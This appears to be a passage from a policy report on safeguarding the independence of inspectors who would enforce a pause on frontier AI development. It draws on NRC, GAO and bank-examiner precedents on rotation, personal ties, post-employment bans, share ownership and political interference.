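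All these limits are too long to matter in a one-year pause. Site A should instead change each inspector's halls, shifts and escorts every few weeks, which is easy because she stays at the same site and most racks are alike. GAO's alternatives to forced moves would also work, including periodic changes of supervisor, monthly visits by managers and two-week assignments elsewhere. NRC residents must now spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. If a pause lasted several years, a limit of about five years at one site, followed by a job elsewhere in the inspectorate, would be a reasonable compromise.

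### Friends, future employers and shares

Resident inspectors live near the people they inspect. According to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), the agency discourages them from attending social events that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. Inspectors who live elsewhere can also compromise their independence. In the one breach that GAO described in 1983, a traveling regional inspector had accepted free show tickets from a utility employee. The NRC suspended him for 30 days without pay and barred him from inspecting that utility's plant.

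Personal ties are harder to avoid among AI specialists. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the company's nonprofit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation had ended and that METR takes no money from frontier AI companies. The timing answers the objection to that investigation, but the relationship would still matter in any new one. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to judge models.

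The inspectorate should allow recruits with ties to AI companies but limit their influence. These recruits should disclose their ties and stay out of cases involving those companies. Two specialists with ties to different companies could review each disputed finding. Few of the 49 staff would have this conflict of interest, because someone like a former shipyard electrician who checks breaker seals is unlikely to know an AI company's directors.

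The prospect of a future job may influence an inspector more than a past job does. A specialist who earns $200,000 and hopes to earn $1 million at the developer has a reason to be lenient. Since 2004, federal law has barred senior examiners who led a bank's examination for at least two of their last twelve months in government from taking paid work at that bank for one year after they leave. A pause statute could apply that rule to every inspector who can mark an anomaly as resolved. Putting the restriction only in a contract might not be enough, because California, where several leading AI companies are based, voids most agreements that restrict where people may work.

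A one-year ban would discourage some recruits, so the inspectorate could pay departing specialists for that year. Paying one person $300,000 would take about 1 percent of the first-year budget. The OPCW's experience suggests that offering good people a longer career in the inspectorate would be cheaper.

Owning shares can give an inspector a conflict of interest even if the inspector never changes jobs. NRC rules forbid many of its employees, their spouses and their minor children to own shares in companies on a list of nuclear businesses. A similar list for an AI pause should include data center operators and chip makers as well as AI developers, since Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic. Shares in a developer's rivals are also a problem, because an inspector who owned them might profit from accusing the developer of cheating.

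Recruits from AI companies may own shares that they cannot easily sell. The inspectorate should not assign them to that company or its competitors until they have sold. Federal employees who must sell can often postpone the capital gains tax, which makes the rule easier to accept, but Congress would have to extend that benefit to the staff of a private inspectorate.

The same questions arise about the people in charge. When President Trump chose Palantir's security chief to run the federal cybersecurity agency, supporters cited his technical credentials, while lawmakers and ethics experts raised possible conflicts of interest (Starks, 2026, *CISA director pick already drawing concern from Hill Dems over Palantir connection*). A pause inspectorate would probably also have to choose between technical expertise and independence, because the people who best understand large clusters have mostly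 worked for the companies that own them.

### Pressure from the government

Inspectors need independence from politicians who could change their reports, as well as from the developer. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, two former officials said that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

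The accounts are anonymous, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but the center is clearly weak even without that evidence. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. An inspectorate with these problems could not reassure anyone outside the government during a pause.

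A fixed term may do little to protect the head of an inspectorate from dismissal. NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, and the law lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Hanson without giving a cause on 13 June 2025, the day after Hanson voted to lengthen residents' tours. Nothing suggests that the vote was the reason.

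A government in dispute with a developer could also press inspectors to find a violation. The statute should therefore protect the findings as well as the officials. It could require the inspectorate to publish its figures on checks and anomalies every week, without approval from any other office. If the figures stopped appearing, outsiders would know within days. The inspectorate should also log every contact with the White House or the developer about an open case, and let inspectors attach a dissent to a finding.

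Departing inspectors can warn of pressure that current inspectors are afraid to mention. NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025) includes an anonymous survey for departing residents, and one of the reasons they can select is "Management Promotes Industry Over Adequate Safety." A pause inspectorate should offer the same option in its own survey, add another about political interference, and publish the totals.
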